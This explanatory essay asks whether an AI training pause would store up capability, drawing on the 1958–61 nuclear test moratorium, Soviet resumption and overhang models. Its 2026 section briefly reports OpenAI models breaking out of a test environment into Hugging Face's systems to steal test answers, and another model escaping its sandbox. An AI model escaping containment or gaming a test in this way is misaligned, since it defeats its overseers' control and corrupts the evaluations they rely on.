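# Do technology moratoria build up capability that is released when they end? The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–61 and the case of an AI training pause

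## What a moratorium stops and what it leaves running

A moratorium is an agreed or self-imposed halt to a specified activity, usually temporary and often without a binding treaty. Governments and companies declare one to allow time to negotiate or to study a danger. Because the halt covers only the activity it names, design work and equipment purchases may continue, and a party may then be able to do considerably more when the halt ends than when it began. The question is whether technology moratoria work this way in practice, so that progress held back during the halt arrives in a jump when it ends.

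The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 without a treaty, and the Soviet Union resumed with a large series of tests in September 1961. Since 2023, some researchers and campaigners have urged a pause on training the most capable AI systems. Critics have answered that chips and methods would keep improving during the pause, so developers would leap ahead once it ended. No government has imposed a general pause of this kind, so both sides have to rely on older cases, measurements of what drives AI progress, and models.

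### Tests and training runs

Countries carry out nuclear tests to learn from the explosions. Weapon designers of the 1950s could calculate only roughly what would happen inside an exploding warhead, so they detonated prototypes and measured the energy released and much else about how the device behaved. Armed forces also used tests to find out how explosions affect ships, buildings or radio signals. A test moratorium cuts off this source of knowledge but doesn't stop the rest of the weapons programme. Laboratories can still draw up new designs, factories can go on building warheads whose designs already work, and crews can keep a test site in order.

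An AI model is a very large set of numbers. A developer makes one through a training run, which adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the model does well on its training material. For the most capable systems, this takes many thousands of specialised chips and weeks or months. Pretraining, the long first stage, gives the model most of its general knowledge. After training, the developer can run the model for customers or for its own staff, which engineers call inference.

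Compute is the amount of calculation a developer uses, measured in arithmetic operations. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute, and it rises when researchers find better methods. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a survey of the 2023 debate, likewise distinguishes progress from better hardware and progress from cleverer ways of making AI. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date, so a developer with ten times the chips and methods three times as efficient has thirty times the effective compute.

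A ban on large training runs does not by itself stop chip makers from selling faster chips or researchers from testing ideas in small experiments. Meanwhile, latent capability builds up, which developers could realise quickly once the ban ends because they kept or gathered its ingredients. The gap between what developers are doing and what they could soon do if allowed is called an overhang. A compute overhang consists of chips and data centres that could be used for larger training runs or more research. An algorithmic overhang consists of known but unused methods that would yield more capability from the same chips.

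How much AI capability keeps growing during a pause depends on which activities the pause bans. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes one of the stricter designs. As a stopgap, the government would require AI companies to spend all of their compute on inference for outside customers, leaving none for training. Even then, the group warns, companies might generate training data for later use, and human engineers would keep making inference cheaper.

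### Delay, catch-up and overshoot

Arguments about overhang often conflate three outcomes. In a permanent delay, progress resumes at its old speed and the lost time is never recovered. In catch-up, progress is faster than before and brings capability back towards the level it would have reached without the halt. In overshoot, capability exceeds that level.

Suppose an index of capability starts at 100 and rises by 10 points a year. After two years it reaches 120, and a halt freezes it there for another two years. When the halt ends, the index rises by 10 points a year under permanent delay, 20 under catch-up and 30 under overshoot.

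| End of year | No halt | Permanent delay | Catch-up | Overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| 4 | 140 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| 5 | 150 | 130 | 140 | 150 |
| 6 | 160 | 140 | 160 | 180 |

Real cases could easily fall between the columns. If the index rose by 15 points a year for the two years after the halt and then by 10 a year again, it would make up only one of the two lost years.

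A fast recovery also does not by itself show that a halt stored up capability. In *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?*, Heninger searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for a clear trend followed by a pause, rapid growth and a return to the earlier trend line. Heninger counted a case as overhang only if something external had caused the pause and better inputs had driven the recovery. These criteria are sensible because many other things can speed up a technology after a pause.

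In the catch-up column, the index never rises above the path without a halt, so the objection to catch-up must be to its speed, which leaves people less time at each level above 120. The index takes two years to climb from 140 to 160 without a halt, but only one with a halt and full catch-up. The halt adds two years at 120 and removes one year from the climb from 120 to 140 and another from the climb from 140 to 160. Whether that is a bad exchange depends on where a year is most useful. It probably is if safety researchers learn far more from a system at 150 than from one at 120. It may be a good one if the extra years at 120 go into security or inspection that would otherwise have come too late.

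A permanent delay makes every level above 120 arrive two years later but leaves the time people have at each level unchanged, so it involves no such trade.

### When an overhang matters

In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, Zach Stein-Perlman gives two conditions that must both hold for a cap on training compute to lead to rapid progress later. Someone must suddenly reverse the cap or evade it, and progress must be able to largely return to where it would have been without the cap.

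An overhang matters only if the cap ends or developers evade it, which is easy to overlook because discussion of overhangs tends to assume that the halt will end. A cap raised in steps also produces a smaller jump than one removed overnight. Stein-Perlman lists several ways a cap might end suddenly: it could expire without the government renewing it, a court could find it illegal, or politicians could repeal it in alarm at a rival country's actions. How easily developers can evade a cap depends largely on the size of training run it forbids. Inspectors could watch for runs above 10²⁶ operations far more easily than for runs above 10²⁰, and by default any fixed threshold gets harder to police as the world's stock of chips grows.

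Stein-Perlman uses two deliberately crude models for the condition about returning to the old path. In the first, shown in the table's catch-up column, progress follows an underlying curve, and a laboratory that stops rejoins the curve when it starts again. In the second, shown in the permanent-delay column, progress resumes at the old rate, so a pause delays it by exactly the pause's length. Stein-Perlman thinks the truth is somewhere between the two but does not know where.

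Full catch-up after a pause seems less likely for two reasons. A laboratory learns from each training run how to do the next, so a run of 10²⁸ operations would go better if the same people had done one of 10²⁷ the year before, and a halt removes that practice. AI progress also speeds up later progress, since better models accelerate research and new products bring in money for the next round of development. Stein-Perlman concludes from such feedback loops that catching up is less realistic than the simple curve implies. The reasoning seems sound, but it doesn't establish how far short of full catch-up the field would fall. If researchers can learn most of what they need from small experiments, the missing practice at large scale would matter little.

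Stein-Perlman adds that whether slowing AI risks an overhang depends on how it is slowed. Making compute more expensive or slowing the spread of ideas leaves no stock of unused inputs. A cap on training compute is the central case because it forbids one use of chips but leaves the chips in place.

### The objection of 2023 and the reply to it

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published an open letter calling for a halt of at least six months on training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Later that year the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) that a pause would make a "fast takeoff" more likely. In a fast takeoff, one or a handful of AI systems suddenly become much more capable and concentrate power in few hands.

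Engineers make systems safe by watching each one misbehave, correcting it, and applying the lesson to the next. Belrose argued that this works when each system is only modestly more powerful than the last, and expected progress to be that gradual normally because extra training compute brings diminishing returns. A pause would disrupt this. Most proposals at the time restricted training but not hardware research. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power that a given sum buys in graphics chips doubled every two and a half years. At that rate, the same sum would buy 16 times as much after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty. If the pause ended all at once, developers could put the whole gain into training immediately. Belrose thought lifting it in stages would only partly help, because the hardware open to developers would still improve faster than normal. Belrose also doubted that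 politicians would manage a careful schedule.

The figures of 16 and 256 apply to very long pauses. At the same doubling time, the accumulated gain would be about 15 per cent after the six months that the open letter asked for, and about 74 per cent after two years. Considering hardware prices alone, the objection is weak against a short halt and strong against a halt of a decade. It is stronger at every length if companies also accumulate more chips and better methods while they wait.

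Belrose's argument is partly out of date. Belrose feared that a pause would confine safety researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4, which developers could "already align pretty well", but a pause beginning now would limit them to far more capable models. According to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic reported in research published in June 2026 that its Claude models already wrote the large majority of the code going into its codebase. The worry that capability would jump when a pause ended does not depend on GPT-4, and critics of a pause still raise it.

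The opposing view is that slowing AI down gives people more time to prepare, and that a rebound is unlikely to cancel all of that gain. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* argues that the burden of proof falls on those who think the rebound matters more, because delay is the first-order effect of a pause and the rebound is a second-order one. According to the essay, they must show both that most progress on alignment (getting AI systems to do what their developers intend) comes from studying models close to superhuman level, and that the rebound is so fast that researchers reach a given level of capability knowing less than they would have without the pause. The essay mainly disputes the claim about the rebound.

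That division seems right, and together with Stein-Perlman's conditions it determines what each side must show. A critic of a pause must show that it would end suddenly, that developers would have a stock of inputs they could quickly turn into capability, and that the loss at the higher levels would outweigh the gain at the lower one. A defender can rebut this argument by refuting any one of these claims, but must still say what people would do with the time. One commenter on Belrose's essay said a pause would be useful only insofar as governments used it to set up rules to reduce risk after it ended.

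### The question in 2026

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reprinted the text with 1,224 names, and within days the programmer Simon Willison gave the number as 1,324. Mowshowitz quotes a tally that put the signers at roughly 4 per cent of staff across Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and at nearly 10 per cent at Anthropic. The signatories asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. They went to the government because competition puts each company and country under pressure not to slow down alone.

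The statement came after OpenAI reported, as Nolan recounts, that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to the test they were taking.

No general pause is in force. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of major AI companies signed an accord at the White House that commits the companies to safety controls and independent audits. It is voluntary and creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Basu summed up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). OpenAI's leaders call it imperative to continue building smarter AI, though with limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people (*People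 must remain in control of the future*). Amodei wants to slow down but considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" (2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

Individual companies have imposed a handful of delays on themselves. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused frontier training efforts in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. On 30 November Anthropic disclosed that it had put off pretraining its next model until at least January, and *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that it will also wait 14 days after training each frontier-advancing model before using it in research to improve later ones.

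Anthropic's delay is a small example of the problem, and informed people already disagree about how large its effect is. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That makes sense if a six-week pause sets a company back six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports a model in which a six-week delay to pretraining, with other research continuing, sets back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The two measures differ somewhat, since Amodei is considering a company's lead and Lifland is considering when dangerous capabilities arrive, but on Lifland's figure the continuing research recovers more than nine-tenths of the lost time. The 14-day wait is much more effective in the same model.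 If Anthropic kept it up throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks.

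## The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–61 and what followed it

By the late 1950s many people feared fallout, the radioactive dust that comes down after a nuclear explosion in the open air. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, count 231 atmospheric tests by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain between 1953 and 1958. Fallout from one of them, the American Bravo shot of 1954, reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Bravo had a yield of 15 megatons, equivalent to the energy released by 15 million tons of TNT.

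The Soviet Union announced at the end of March 1958 that it was halting its tests. That summer, scientists from both sides met in Geneva to work out whether anyone could police a ban. They concluded that a network of 170 control posts would detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton and 90 per cent of underground ones down to five kilotons. On 22 August, the day after they finished, President Eisenhower offered to stop American tests for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. The year and talks on a permanent ban would both begin on 31 October.

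### A rush, then a truce without terms

The offer left ten weeks for more tests, and all three powers used them. The United States carried out 77 tests in 1958, up from 32 the year before. The Soviet Union carried out 34, up from 16, even though it had suspended its own testing for about half the year.

The fullest account of the American side is Ogle (1985), *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing*. It draws on Ogle's years as head of the test division at Los Alamos, one of the two American laboratories that designed nuclear weapons. He died before finishing the book, and four colleagues completed it and added an epilogue. The foreword is by John Foster, who became director of the other laboratory, Livermore, in 1961. Foster notes that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had agreed to the date for talks but not to a moratorium. Soviet tests continued until 3 November. Officials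 at the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that ran the American weapons programme, discussed resuming American tests at once if more Soviet tests followed, but none did.

The rush makes it harder to compare testing before and after the halt, because some of the 1958 tests would otherwise have taken place in 1959. It also meant that the designers lost little in the first months of the halt. Ogle recalls that the testers were exhausted and mostly welcomed the break, and that the laboratories had more measurements from the last series than their computers could properly process. A government that announced an AI pause ten weeks ahead should probably expect a similar rush of training runs.

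In August 1959 Eisenhower extended the suspension to the end of the year. Britain said it would not test while the talks showed promise, and the Soviet Union pledged not to test unless the Western powers did. On 29 December Eisenhower let the suspension expire. He said the United States considered itself free to test but would announce any resumption first. Khrushchev replied the next day that his country would not test unless the West did. For the next twenty months the halt rested only on these two statements. France, which had promised nothing, exploded its first bomb in February 1960.

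The negotiators came closest to a treaty in spring 1960. They had agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, and to suspend small underground tests. They left the number of inspections and the length of that suspension to a summit in Paris in May. On 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, which ended the chance of an agreement at the summit. President Kennedy tried again in 1961, but by then the Soviet delegation showed little interest in an agreement.

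### Designing without explosions

Neither country stopped designing weapons during the halt. In January 1961 Harold Brown, then director of Livermore, reported that much more elaborate calculations and some experiments had served as a "partial substitute" for tests, and that progress had been real but considerably slower. Livermore badly wanted to test again, which gave Brown a strong reason to stress the damage, so his admission of real progress is more believable. In February the AEC's commissioners told Kennedy that another six months without tests did not particularly worry them, but that a much longer halt did.

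That spring, according to Ogle, one laboratory told the AEC that the armed forces were still asking for new warheads. To meet this demand without explosions, the laboratory was trying to put the results of all earlier tests on a common basis of calculation. Designers could keep using the old measurements long after the tests had stopped.

Some experiments came very close to nuclear testing. At the start of the moratorium, Ogle writes, the testers hoped that the government might still allow shots with "just a little" yield. In 1960 and 1961 Los Alamos secretly carried out about 35 "hydronuclear" experiments. In each one, technicians set off a weapon's chemical explosive around so little fissile material that the nuclear energy released was less than that of a pound of TNT. Los Alamos wanted to learn whether an accident that ignited the explosive at a single point could cause a nuclear explosion.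 Designers could use the results to assess safety, but not to find out whether a complete weapon would give its full yield.

Other permitted work kept people and equipment busy without advancing weapon design much. Engineers in Nevada tested reactors for a nuclear rocket. Livermore planned nuclear explosions to dig harbours and canals, under a programme called Plowshare. Between December 1959 and March 1960, researchers set off chemical explosives in salt cavities to test whether a large cavity would muffle an underground nuclear explosion. The cavities muffled the blasts about as much as theory predicted.

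Much less is known about Soviet design work. The best evidence is the 1961 tests, which included devices very different from those of 1958. Soviet designers must have done at least part of the work on these devices during the moratorium.

### How American readiness ran down

A party that wants to use its new designs also needs readiness, meaning the staff, sites, equipment and plans needed to resume a halted activity at short notice. Eisenhower told his officials to maintain readiness, but most of Ogle's account of the moratorium describes how they failed to do so, especially for tests in the Pacific.

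Those tests had depended on a group of about 60 military planners at Los Alamos, who collected the experimenters' requirements and arranged transport and facilities. The government disbanded the group in August 1959. Ogle considers this possibly the most serious single step in winding down the ability to test in the atmosphere. The Army had 1,000 people at the Eniwetok test site at the end of 1958, fewer than 400 by the following July and 20 by December. Ogle reports that the Air Force Special Weapons Center went from about 1,000 people to 14, presumably counting only those who worked on tests. In late 1959 the Secretary of Defense ordered all preparations for nuclear tests to stop on 1 January 1960. Joint Task Force 7, the military body that had run the Pacific operations, closed on 30 June 1961, two months before the Soviet Union resumed testing.

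One reason was money, since Eisenhower was trying to cut the federal budget. The other was that by the spring of 1959 nearly everyone in the government expected any future tests to take place underground or in space, because public fear of fallout would rule out the atmosphere even if the talks failed. Paying for ships, aircraft and islands therefore seemed wasteful.

American officials also worried about appearances. In May 1961 the AEC's head of weapons work warned that news of preparations might suggest that the United States was not negotiating in good faith. After reporters toured the Nevada site in July and wrote about new tunnels, officials followed a rule of doing nothing the press could notice. They put off drilling holes and buying cable, which would soon be very scarce. The Soviet government faced no free press. Time's reporters wrote that most military experts and scientists thought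 the Soviet Union must have prepared its tests for at least a year. Time's *The Atom* also puts the number of American weapons then waiting for a test at 30.

Underground readiness held up much better. According to the epilogue to Ogle's book, this was because the rocket programme, Plowshare and research on detecting explosions had kept many of the same specialists at work in Nevada and had paid for some of the tunnels. The four colleagues even think the country was better prepared to test underground in late 1961 than it would have been a year or more earlier, though they credit luck rather than planning. No comparable work had kept the Pacific organisation together. An AI company under a training ban would be more like the Nevada site in this respect, because serving customers would keep its engineers working and its chips running.

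### September 1961

On 28 August 1961 the American negotiator in Geneva offered new terms, including a possible ban on all tests. Two days later Soviet radio announced that the country would resume testing, and the first explosion followed on 1 September. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed on 3 September that both sides at least give up tests that produced fallout. The Soviet Union exploded two more bombs on 4 and 5 September. Kennedy then ordered American tests to resume underground. He told Adlai Stevenson, his ambassador to the United Nations, that the Soviets "had spit in our eye three times."

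In the foreword, Foster counts 45 Soviet shots in 65 days, about one every 35 hours. Fourteen exceeded a megaton. The largest, on 30 October, remains the most powerful explosion anyone has set off. Foster gives its yield as 63 megatons, which is too high. American analysts put it at 58 in January 1962, and Ogle, in his own chapters, calls it a 50-megaton device that "went a little large". Russian accounts published since the Cold War give about 50, the figure now generally accepted.

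### Nougat and Dominic

The American underground series, Operation Nougat, began on 15 September, two weeks after the first Soviet explosion. AEC headquarters had told the laboratories that keeping to the date mattered more than the measurements. According to Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, his senior staff unanimously thought that this "appears insane". A planning paper from mid-August had estimated that the site could support perhaps only four tests with a reasonable prospect of useful data.

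The first shot, Antler, leaked radioactive gas into its tunnel. Similar contamination delayed later tests, and Livermore fell behind, although it had begun with more tunnels than Los Alamos had holes. In early 1962 Livermore was still getting little information from its instruments. Contractors' employment rose from 5,326 to 6,454 in the four weeks to 9 December, and in early March the official in charge of field operations warned that staff could not keep up the pace. Ogle dates the ability to collect good data underground to the summer of 1962. Most of the delay came from learning to test underground, which the United States had hardly done before the halt.

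Operation Dominic, the Pacific series, did not start until 25 April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet Union resumed testing. A new task force had to assemble ships, aircraft and people, and it worked from Christmas Island, then under British control, instead of Eniwetok. Aircraft dropped most of the bombs. Rockets from Johnston Island carried others to high altitude so that the armed forces could learn how explosions there affected radar, radio and incoming warheads. These launches went badly, and a shot called Bluegill succeeded only on the fourth attempt, in late October. The operation ended in early November.

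Political reluctance probably accounts for at least as much of the eight-month delay as the empty test site does. Foster's foreword stresses how painful and costly the return to testing was, but Ogle is more careful about blaming lost readiness. He thinks the task force would have used Eniwetok if the government had maintained it, but doubts that the operation would have begun sooner or taught the designers more. Kennedy disliked atmospheric testing and kept hoping for a treaty. Ogle describes him as "dragging his heels all the way", and the plans changed whenever the prospects for a treaty did.

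### Counting the tests

If a backlog of tests had built up during the halt, both countries should have tested more afterwards than their earlier trends would suggest. The test counts that the American and Russian governments published in the 1990s allow a rough check.

| Year | Soviet tests | American tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 6 | 18 |
| 1956 | 9 | 18 |
| 1957 | 16 | 32 |
| 1958 | 34 | 77 |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 |
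| 1960 | 0 | 0 |
| 1961 | 59 | 10 |
| 1962 | 79 | 96 |
| 1963 | 0 | 47 |

The Soviet figure for 1961 is higher than Foster's 45, presumably because American instruments missed some of the smallest shots.

The Soviet Union carried out 59 tests in the last four months of 1961, more than in the whole of any earlier year. But designers' knowledge depends more on all the tests they have done than on the number in one year, so the running total is a better measure of it. Extending a straight line through the Soviet figures for 1955 to 1957 gives about 131 tests for 1959 to 1962. The actual number was 138, which is almost exactly complete catch-up in the terms used earlier for capability. The same calculation for the United States gives about 217 tests, but it carried out 106, so it made up roughly half.

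Three years make a flimsy trend, and the answer depends on the baseline. Had the Soviet Union simply repeated its 1957 total every year, it would have carried out 64 tests in those four years, and 138 looks like a large overshoot. Had it repeated its 1958 total, it would have reached 136. The American total falls short on all three baselines. Including 1963 lowers the Soviet result too, because the Soviet Union did not test at all that year, and its total of 138 then compares with about 177 on the straight line. In August 1963 the three powers signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which allowed only underground tests. (The American military chiefs supported it on condition that the country stayed ready to resume the others.)

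Counting tests also gives a small safety shot the same weight as a 25-megaton bomb. *Atmospheric Nuclear Weapons Testing, 1951-1963* (Fehner and Gosling, 2006) records 120 US tests in Nevada alone from 1951 to 1958. Many served to measure damage to equipment or to train troops, so a country can double its number of tests without getting better weapons.

### What the Soviet Union gained

The American government asked a panel under the physicist Hans Bethe to assess the Soviet test series. The panel, formally the Foreign Weapons Evaluation Group, consisted mainly of scientists from Los Alamos and Livermore and met three times between November 1961 and January 1962. It worked largely from radioactive debris. The mix of isotopes in the debris depends on a bomb's materials and how completely they reacted, so analysts could infer a good deal about the design and sometimes estimate the bomb's weight.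 A missile can carry only so much weight, so a lighter warhead of the same yield is a better weapon.

The panel found twelve tests between 1.5 and 5 megatons, and the declassified text describes nine of them. Three appeared to be proof tests (checks that a finished design works) of devices from 1958. A fourth closely resembled a 1958 shot, and two more were "modest but significant improvements" on that year's bombs. The remaining three left debris markedly different from the others and were hard to interpret, as was a separate 25-megaton test. Six of the nine described tests therefore confirmed or refined existing Soviet designs, and three represented something new.

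More than half of the smaller bombs that left usable debris were boosted, meaning that a little fusion fuel inside the core raised the yield of the fission explosion. The panel saw this as a considerable increase in Soviet interest in boosting. However, it found no Soviet devices in one range of low weights, and thought the Soviet Union would need more tests to match American technology in that range.

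Overall, the panel credited Soviet designers with "very solid knowledge of the functioning of thermonuclear weapons". Time's *The Atom Decision to Test* gave a more alarming account of the panel's findings, reporting that the Soviet Union was catching up in many areas and had passed the United States in some. The declassified report omits most of the weights, so it is hard to tell how far Time exaggerated. Both accounts describe the Soviet Union as closing a gap, and neither describes it as decisively ahead.

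The gains seem real, but it is less clear that the halt made them larger. If testing had continued after 1958, Soviet designers could have tried the new devices one by one and corrected their mistakes. They would probably have reached the same point earlier. The halt delayed these lessons, and the designers then learned many of them within ten weeks once testing resumed. Bethe had argued in early 1961 that the Soviet Union was unlikely to catch up under a complete test ban. The tests of that autumn do not refute this, since the ban he had in mind would have prevented them.

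New weapons also arrived more slowly than new knowledge. Bradbury had said at the start of the moratorium that a design took four years to get from test to stockpile. In their joint estimate of 7 September 1961, *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing*, the American intelligence agencies judged that development tests were very unlikely to change Soviet military strength within the next few months. Factories had to build the new warheads, and missiles had to be ready to carry them. An AI developer, by contrast, can put a new model into use within weeks of training it, so a burst of learning would turn into usable capability much faster.

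### Berlin and the largest bomb

The intelligence estimate gave technical and political reasons for the Soviet decision to resume testing. The technical reasons had grown stronger as the halt went on. Soviet designers wanted to develop missile defences, lighter warheads and weapons that used less fissile material, and they may have wanted to check untested weapons already in the stockpile. Khrushchev said that his military leaders were pressing for tests. The political reasons concerned Berlin, where he was trying to force the Western powers to accept a change in the status of West Berlin. East Germany closed the border there on 13 August, and Kennedy sent reinforcements. According to the estimate, earlier displays of strength had not moved the West, and tests were a more forceful one. It concluded that the Soviets had probably made the decision in late July, after "many months" of contingency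 preparations at the test sites.

In its announcement, the Soviet government instead cited the Western military build-up and French testing, and said the United States was about to resume underground tests. The last claim had some basis. Kennedy had asked a group of scientists, the Ad Hoc Panel on Nuclear Testing, to examine the technical case for new tests. Its report covers American and Soviet warheads as well as detection. In early August he decided to prepare for underground tests, but not yet to carry them out.

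The largest bomb fits the political explanation best. Soviet weapon scientists later recalled that Khrushchev told them on 10 July 1961 to prepare for tests in the autumn. That would have given them sixteen weeks before the explosion on 30 October, or about fourteen if the decision came in late July, as American intelligence thought. They could work so quickly because they were enlarging a kind of bomb they already understood. The bomb was far too heavy for any existing missile. Time reported that its yield could have been well over 100 megatons if the builders had used a uranium casing instead of a lead one.

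In October 1961 the AEC's scientific advisers were convinced that the United States could also produce a weapon of 50 to 100 megatons soon after an order from the president. The AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, told Kennedy, who apparently told him at once to forget it. Both countries had the latent capability to build such a bomb, but only the Soviet Union saw a use for it. The Soviet bomb's sudden appearance that month is therefore little evidence of how much capability had built up during the moratorium.

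The wish to impress other governments cannot explain the whole series, however, because proof tests of three-year-old designs and boosted bombs of a few kilotons would not have impressed them. Most plausibly, Soviet designers had a backlog of technical work, the Berlin crisis determined when they could carry it out, and Khrushchev added the giant bomb for effect.

### Designs that had waited

The American laboratories also had a backlog. In May 1961 Bradbury reported that Los Alamos had five devices waiting to be tested and could test them about two weeks apart if it had suitable facilities in Nevada. The laboratories had also approved some weapons for the stockpile on the basis of calculations, without testing them. Whether such designs worked matters a great deal for the overhang argument, because a design that fails its first test was not latent capability, even if its owner believed it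 was.

The weapons approved without tests seemed at first to work very well. The epilogue to Ogle's book says that most, if not all, of the weapons tested at Christmas Island performed admirably, but that this gave a false impression, because underground tests later in the 1960s brought "dismaying results". Robert Thorn, deputy director of Los Alamos, told a congressional panel in 1985 that some of the untested weapons had proved sound and others had not. The epilogue claims that if the moratorium had continued, a large fraction of the American stockpile would have been in serious trouble by the mid-1960s.

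These witnesses were not neutral. The four colleagues had spent much of their careers on nuclear tests, Thorn spoke for a weapons laboratory, and all of them were arguing against a test ban in 1985. They give no count of failures, so "a large fraction" is impossible to check. But their basic claim that some untested designs failed is believable, partly because it reflects badly on the designers. Thorn admitted that they had trusted their calculations too much and had not realised how little they knew.

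He also described a more recent case, in which Los Alamos designed a new strategic weapon with far better computers than those of 1961 and approved it for production. People then realized that the weapon might be used under a condition the tests had not covered. Most of those involved saw no need for another test, but a few insisted on one. The weapon failed dramatically in that test, after production had begun.

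## How preparations to resume testing were watched and missed

The moratorium forbade nuclear explosions, which are hard to hide in the open air because they send out a pressure wave, a radio pulse and radioactive dust that the wind carries for thousands of kilometres. Preparing for a test takes ships, aircraft, cable, instruments and a lot of desk work, most of which a military power also needs for other purposes. During the halt, American officials had to find out whether the Soviet Union was testing in secret and whether it was preparing to test openly. They put most of their effort into detecting secret tests, but the Soviet Union resumed testing openly.

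Evidence of preparations also proves much less than evidence of a test, because only a test breaches the halt, whatever its motive. Eisenhower had told his officials to stay ready, so a Soviet observer who learned of new tunnels in Nevada could not infer that the Americans were about to use them. An observer can conclude from preparations at most that the halt has become more likely to end, and roughly how soon it could.

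### A network for detecting explosions

In early 1958, before either side had stopped testing, the National Security Council, the president's committee on foreign and defence policy, asked whether anyone could monitor a halt. A working group under Hans Bethe wrote the answer, which *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC* (Lay, 1958) announced to the council's members. It describes a network that the US Air Force had set up around the Soviet Union with some British help.

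Microphones at ten acoustic stations recorded changes in air pressure too slow for anyone to hear. They gave the time of an explosion to within about ten minutes and its position to within about 100 miles. Nine seismic stations recorded ground tremors. Another eight stations had antennas to detect the radio pulse from an explosion, but they also picked up very similar pulses from millions of lightning flashes, so analysts needed another method to find out roughly when to look. Aircraft from Japan and Alaska carried filter papers that trapped radioactive dust, the best proof that an explosion was nuclear. By March 1958 the network had identified 48 Soviet tests, five of them from the filter papers alone.

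The group put the chance of detecting and identifying an explosion in the lower atmosphere over the Soviet Union or China at 90 per cent or more for 10 kilotons, but only about 30 per cent for 3 kilotons. Underground tests were much harder to identify. Every year the Soviet Union had about 140 tremors at least as strong as those from a 10-kiloton underground explosion, and seismologists could recognise only half of them as earthquakes. To detect explosions as small as one kiloton, the group wanted about 70 stations inside the Soviet Union and China, and inspectors would still have had some 300 unexplained tremors a year to investigate.

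In March 1961, Fisk reported on behalf of a panel of scientists and officers that the network also had essentially no ability to detect explosions above 30 to 50 kilometres (*Letter from Fisk to McCloy*). The panel hoped that satellites would help. It estimated that a full international system, with ground stations and satellites, would cost about $2 billion to install and $500 million a year to run.

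Even that system would have recorded only explosions. Design work, which the moratorium allowed, gives off no signal that an instrument abroad could detect, and research on AI methods would be about as hard to observe from outside. Work at a test site is easier to see, but the government had to rely on informants and other intelligence to learn of it. In a passage for the 1958 report, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) wrote that such sources would help mainly by detecting preparations and indicating the area involved.

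According to Fisk, intelligence had for twelve years alerted the network to roughly where and when the Soviets were preparing tests. However, the panel rated the ability to detect preparations for a secret test as "poor-to-good", a very wide range, and expected detection to become harder under a ban.

Control posts and inspectors inside the Soviet Union might have helped indirectly to detect test preparations. The CIA expected them to improve intelligence on many other Soviet activities, and counted this as a bonus. Soviet leaders expected the same, but counted it against inspection, which they regarded as a cover for spying.

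### The warning record

The earliest forecast was also the best. In March 1958 the CIA judged that, under an elaborate inspection system, the Soviet Union would be more likely to "abrogate a test moratorium under some false pretense" than to test in secret. The two sides never set up such a system, but the Soviet Union still resumed testing openly.

The intelligence agencies assessed Soviet intentions several times. *Probable Soviet Position on Nuclear Weapons Testing* (1959) divided the considerations behind Soviet policy into technical, strategic and political ones. *Probable Short-Term Reactions to U.S. Resumption of Nuclear Tests* (January 1961) assumed that the United States would resume first. The agencies thought the Soviet Union had technical reasons to test and would follow in time, but would probably hold back from open tests at first so that it could condemn the American ones more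 effectively. The intelligence chiefs of the Air Force and the Joint Staff rejected the whole estimate, mainly because they thought it exaggerated the importance of world opinion.

In March 1961 Fisk's panel reported that the Soviet Union was known to be continuing "a vigorous weapons development program". The panel added that the Soviet Union could have tested in secret, but that intelligence did not support the idea that it had. The next signs came from the talks in Geneva, where the American delegation complained on 21 April that the Soviet side would not move on even the smallest point. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the spring talks, John McCloy, Kennedy's disarmament adviser, concluded that Soviet negotiators meant to avoid a prompt treaty.

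Four days later the agencies issued a special estimate, SNIE 11-9-61, "Possibility of Soviet Nuclear Testing During the Moratorium", on the likelihood of secret tests. They had still not ruled out such tests by 7 September, when *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* cited the estimate as their last assessment. The agencies wrote that if there had been secret tests, some of the new tests would build on the results.

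The January and April estimates were therefore about how the Soviet Union would respond to American tests and whether it was cheating. Instead, the Soviet Union openly resumed testing before the United States did. According to the September estimate, Soviet leaders had made a similar assumption. In the spring they probably expected the United States to resume soon and take the blame. By July or August they could see that it had not decided to, and they had to decide for themselves whether to resume.

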